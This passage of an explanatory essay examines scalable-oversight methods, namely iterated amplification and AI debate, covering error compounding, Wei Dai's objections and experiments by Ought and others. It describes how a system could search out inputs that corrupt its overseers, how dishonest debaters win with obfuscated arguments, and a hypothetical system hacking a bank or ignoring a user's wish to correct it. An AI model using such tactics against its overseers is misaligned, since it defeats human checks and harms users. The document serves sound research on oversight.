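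Researchers also need retests to learn whether a probability describes a group or each of its members. Suppose 60 per cent of a group call an apology sincere. It may be that 60 per cent of them would always call it sincere and the others never would, or that every member would call it sincere 60 per cent of the time. One round of answers can't distinguish these cases. In a second round, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about 52 per cent would in the second. Developers therefore can't infer a particular person's judgment from a model that has learned only the group's proportions.

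Once the target is a distribution, "answer as Ana would" can mean several things. Training a model to predict her recorded answers pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the record. If the developer then draws answers at random from those probabilities, the model will be as changeable as Ana. If the developer always takes the most likely answer, the model will be steadier than she is and will hide her indecision. Majority voting also hides indecision. If Ana would call an apology sincere 60 per cent of the time, and the model matches her, the majority of 101 answers drawn independently from it would call the apology sincere about 98 per cent of the time.

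The developer also has to choose the situations in which the copies answer. If Ana is generous in the morning and suspicious by evening, the majority depends on how many copies answer as her morning self. The researchers in the TASTE study had different preferences before and after talking to a colleague. A developer might reasonably prefer the later set, but the frequencies alone don't justify that choice, just as Ana's dispositions didn't justify favouring her sober answers over her drunken ones.

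A system could also keep the whole distribution and use it to decide when to act. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that when people disagree, a system should choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or wait while they deliberate further. The same could apply when one person is divided. A system that predicts Ana's 60 to 40 split can ask her again, whereas one that outputs only "sincere" has no basis for doing so. Waiting isn't always possible, however. A driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right around an obstacle, even if unsure which is better.

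## Does indeterminacy beyond human reach matter to amplification?

An amplified system depends only on the answers that Ana and her copies give to the questions they receive. None of them will have to add two numbers with 10^20 digits, so it may do no harm if no fact settles which function she computes for numbers that large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such oversight methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. If these methods succeed, the indeterminacy that philosophers have failed to remove affects only questions that Ana and her copies never receive.

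### Two functions and one tree

A second function could differ from addition only when a number has more than 10^20 digits. If a tree of Anas adds 1,024 numbers, each below 57, by halving the list at every level, no total in the tree can exceed 1,024 × 56 = 57,344, which has five digits. The exception never applies, so both functions produce the same subquestions, replies and total.

The same reasoning works for other tasks. Suppose two functions, H and H′, agree on every input a person could get through in one sitting, where the input includes any replies from copies. The copies at the bottom of the tree see only a question, so H and H′ give the same answers there. The copies one level up then receive the same replies, so they also give the same answers, and this continues to the top. The argument requires that the chain of questions ends and that each sitting stays within human limits,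 but it holds whether or not Ana means addition or anything else.

If two functions differ on a question that a person could answer, as addition and Kripke's original quaddition do, asking the person settles which is right. If they differ only on questions that no person could answer, the difference never affects the system's output. A developer can accept this argument without deciding whether meaning comes from dispositions, mechanisms or communities.

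### More short questions than anyone can answer

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed a strict way to keep questions small. Each copy would see only very short pieces of text and would pass longer material along without reading it. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which could respond to perhaps the billion most common queries.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders points out that a lookup table of the person's responses to every permitted input could then replace the person. The finitude problem disappears because the table ends, and nobody needs to know how it would continue.

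Whether people could actually fill in the table depends on how many queries it covers. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 queries would include nothing that would corrupt a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. Saunders estimates that these numbers correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English. A person who answers one query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through roughly 200,000 a year. At that rate, a table of 10^8 queries would take 500 years of one person's work, which a large company could afford, and a table of 10^30 would take 5 × 10^24 years.

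Ana could read any 38-word question in a few seconds and would have some response to it, but nobody could collect more than a tiny fraction of her responses. A system trained on those collected would have to extrapolate to the rest, and it could answer incorrectly on a question Ana would find easy. The deflationary argument doesn't remove this problem, which is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy because there is a fact about what Ana would say.

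Developers can check a sample of the system's answers against the real Ana, as iterated amplification does during training. This works well if the questions they don't check resemble the ones they do.

### How the questions become unusual

Above the bottom of the tree, every copy reads text that a machine wrote. Christiano worried that some of it might be an "attack", a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. His defence was to break questions up until no piece was complicated enough to contain one. To measure complexity, he imagined a process that thinks up queries at random and produces query Q with probability µ(Q):

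k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Under this definition of complexity, rare queries count as complex. A subquestion is often simpler than the question it came from, because many questions lead to it. "When did this happen?" could come up in studying the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. If the simplest attack is more complex than the questions that copies must answer without splitting them further, the group can handle a complicated query without showing any copy something dangerous. Christiano was sure that this definition was not yet the right one.

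A measure based on random queries is of little use for queries that somebody has searched for. Suppose Ana would respond badly to 100 of the 10^8 queries in the smaller table. A tree that draws 1,023 of them at random has about a one in a thousand chance of including a bad one. But a program that learns which replies get its work approved may find one of the 100 and use it every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to notice.

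Joe Carlsmith points out that odd behaviour on odd inputs needn't be catastrophic. This is reassuring about inputs that turn up by accident, but much less so about inputs that a search process chooses.

Long deliberation can also lead the system to unfamiliar questions, even though each copy works only briefly. Christiano gives an example in which every step looks harmless. One copy asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and asks another copy which behaviour best serves those values. The second copy may recommend something that fits the description but ignores the user, including any wish the user has to correct it. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. Ana may never have had to choose between those two questions, so her record gives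 little indication of which she would ask.

### How errors compound

Even familiar questions cause trouble if there are enough of them. The tree for 1,024 numbers contains 1,023 additions. If each copy slips once in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that every addition is right is

0.99^1,023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 29,000. Suppose instead that three copies do each addition and the tree uses the answer that at least two of them give. At least two of the three slip with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and the chance that every majority is right rises to about 0.74.

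| Copies for each addition | Chance that a majority is right | Chance that all 1,023 majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.99 |

Voting therefore corrects independent slips with little extra computation, but it doesn't correct Dora's habit of never carrying, because all her copies would share it. A small amount of shared error is enough to spoil a large tree. If one question in a thousand misleads every copy, a tree with 1,023 randomly drawn questions has a 0.36 probability of containing no misleading questions, however many copies vote on each question.

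Christiano separates the two problems. He uses "reliability amplification" for dealing with chance failures, such as a copy that has a destructive urge one day in a million, and "security amplification" for dealing with inputs that would corrupt any copy. Adding copies doesn't help with such inputs, because showing the same persuasive argument to ten copies would corrupt all ten.

Independent errors are easiest to arrange when a program can verify each step. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes an experiment of this kind, MAKER, in which language models used voting to complete a million steps without an error. It argues that when language models do the checking, the main obstacle is that the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI outputs will be more correlated than human ones,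 because the systems share weights, data and training methods. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post based on the paper, adds that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Wei Dai's objections to small questions

The engineer Wei Dai objected that splitting work into small questions loses knowledge people can't put into words. A translator may need to see a whole sentence to use what she knows about French. If each copy sees two or three words, nobody in the tree can use that knowledge. Christiano credits Dai with this example and accepts the loss. He says that after enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary.

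In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that the same loss affects the ability to be helpful. To divide a task well, a person draws on a sense of what the user means, what the user would object to, and how to balance the user's wishes, and much of this may also be available only when the person sees the whole request. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, and copies who see only fragments would likewise take requests too literally without realizing it. Dai imagines asking such a system to make some money and finding that it has hacked into his bank, because the copies didn't realize he would think that wrong.

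Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which he expected even a modestly capable system to avoid. He most wanted to rule out a system that hides its actions to escape correction. He agreed that a small set of simple responses could not reliably detect ambiguity at first, but he hoped the system would get better at this, and at understanding its user, as amplification continued.

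He also suggested that the system could learn what it lacked from outside sources, including human experts. Dai thought this only moved the problem to the experts, since consulting them in large chunks may corrupt them and the answers the system learns from, while consulting them in small chunks again misses what they can't put into words. Dai asked why anyone should use people if they only carry out tiny mechanical steps that a programmer could write down. Christiano answered that even with short inputs, people can do much more than hand-written code. More importantly, he thought amplification could turn a method that works but is far too slow into a practical one.

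Dai later said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigibility", and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection. The objection remains a serious problem for the deflationary argument. Short inputs make it possible to record Ana's function completely, but the record covers only her responses to fragments. If she judges an apology by the tone of the whole letter, a tree of copies who each read one line may compute a definite function that isn't her judgment of apologies.

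Christiano has some evidence that a tree can recover a judgment by a different method. He played three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to the pixel. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. Saunders notes that this is very unlike how people see. The difference hardly matters for cats, because anyone can check the answer by looking at the picture, but nobody can check a verdict on a thousand-page plan that way.

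### Tests of decomposition

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

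Without any argument, the judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and at another plausible setting the method accepted 9 of the false claims. Different judges also gave widely different estimates for the same step, although each step was only a few lines long.

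The mistakes look much like the ones Dai predicted. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the claim. He meant immature adults, but the signs of this were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character quotation. In 8 of the 9 wrongly accepted trees, the judges hadn't noticed that evidence the claim needed was missing. Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help.

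*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used a fixed decomposition, in which a model summarized passages of a book and then summarized the summaries. Training started with the passage summaries. The lower summaries can help a person judge a higher one without reading the whole book. The person also doesn't have to decide how to divide the task, which is one of the hardest things amplification requires. But a person who relies on the summaries can't notice a theme that all of them left out.

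More recent work gives reasons to be careful with encouraging results. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple methods seemed to help people check a model's answers. People probably did well partly because they had knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time when the system at the top is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about 91 per cent.

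### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In debate, a relative of amplification, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters can break a large argument into parts and follow only the part they disagree about, so the judge can settle one small question instead of reading the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if an AI's own reasoning was short, a version that people could judge in full might be too long for the AI to write out.

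Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report experiments with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number designed to be hard to factor. A fast test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range again. With 1,024 ranges and one false statement, a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

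Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about their physics questions, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports their answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After several rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has a stock of plausible falsehoods to build on.

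The judge in this story would answer any single step correctly, but the wrong side can still win because the judge sees so few steps. So even if Kripke's problem were completely solved, and every small question had a definite and correct human answer, the system's final answer could still be wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They expected many important decisions to lack such an argument, and thought the problem limited amplification as well as debate.

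Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until the last one is small enough for the human to judge.

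Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true and still reject her conclusion. Alice gains only by showing that an estimate is wrong, which she can't do reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough estimates with not much more computing power than Alice has.

The drawback is that Bob can treat a correct argument with the same suspicion. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

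probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this, ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, this minimum is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in a single round, so the method is practical only for very stable or shallow arguments. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

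### Debate with a judge who makes mistakes

The proof treats the human's answer at the last level as the truth, so an argument that ends in one of the judge's systematic errors counts as correct. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate might amplify judges' existing tendencies, so that those who correct a bias once somebody points it out reach better verdicts, while those who welcome support for their prejudices reach worse ones. Debate could do harm when judges fall below some threshold of ability, though this is only an intuition.

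Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a weaker assumption about the judge, that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob may change the human's answers to up to that fraction of questions however he likes. Alice can then win only if her argument would hold up under any pattern of human error within that limit, at least when both debaters have unlimited computing power.

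Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 0.1 per cent, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case has eight steps and needs all of them, he can defeat it by changing one answer. If she has 25 pieces of evidence, each depending on a different question, and needs only 13 of them, she still wins after he removes ten.

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they ordinarily meet, but on nearly all of the strange questions that trained debaters steer towards. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions the debaters produce, but would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

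Dai raised another difficulty, using a case where the human is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers concern that program, so Bob could change all of those and stay within his limit. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far this applies to human judges.

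He also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which would provide a partial check. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance for human error by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.
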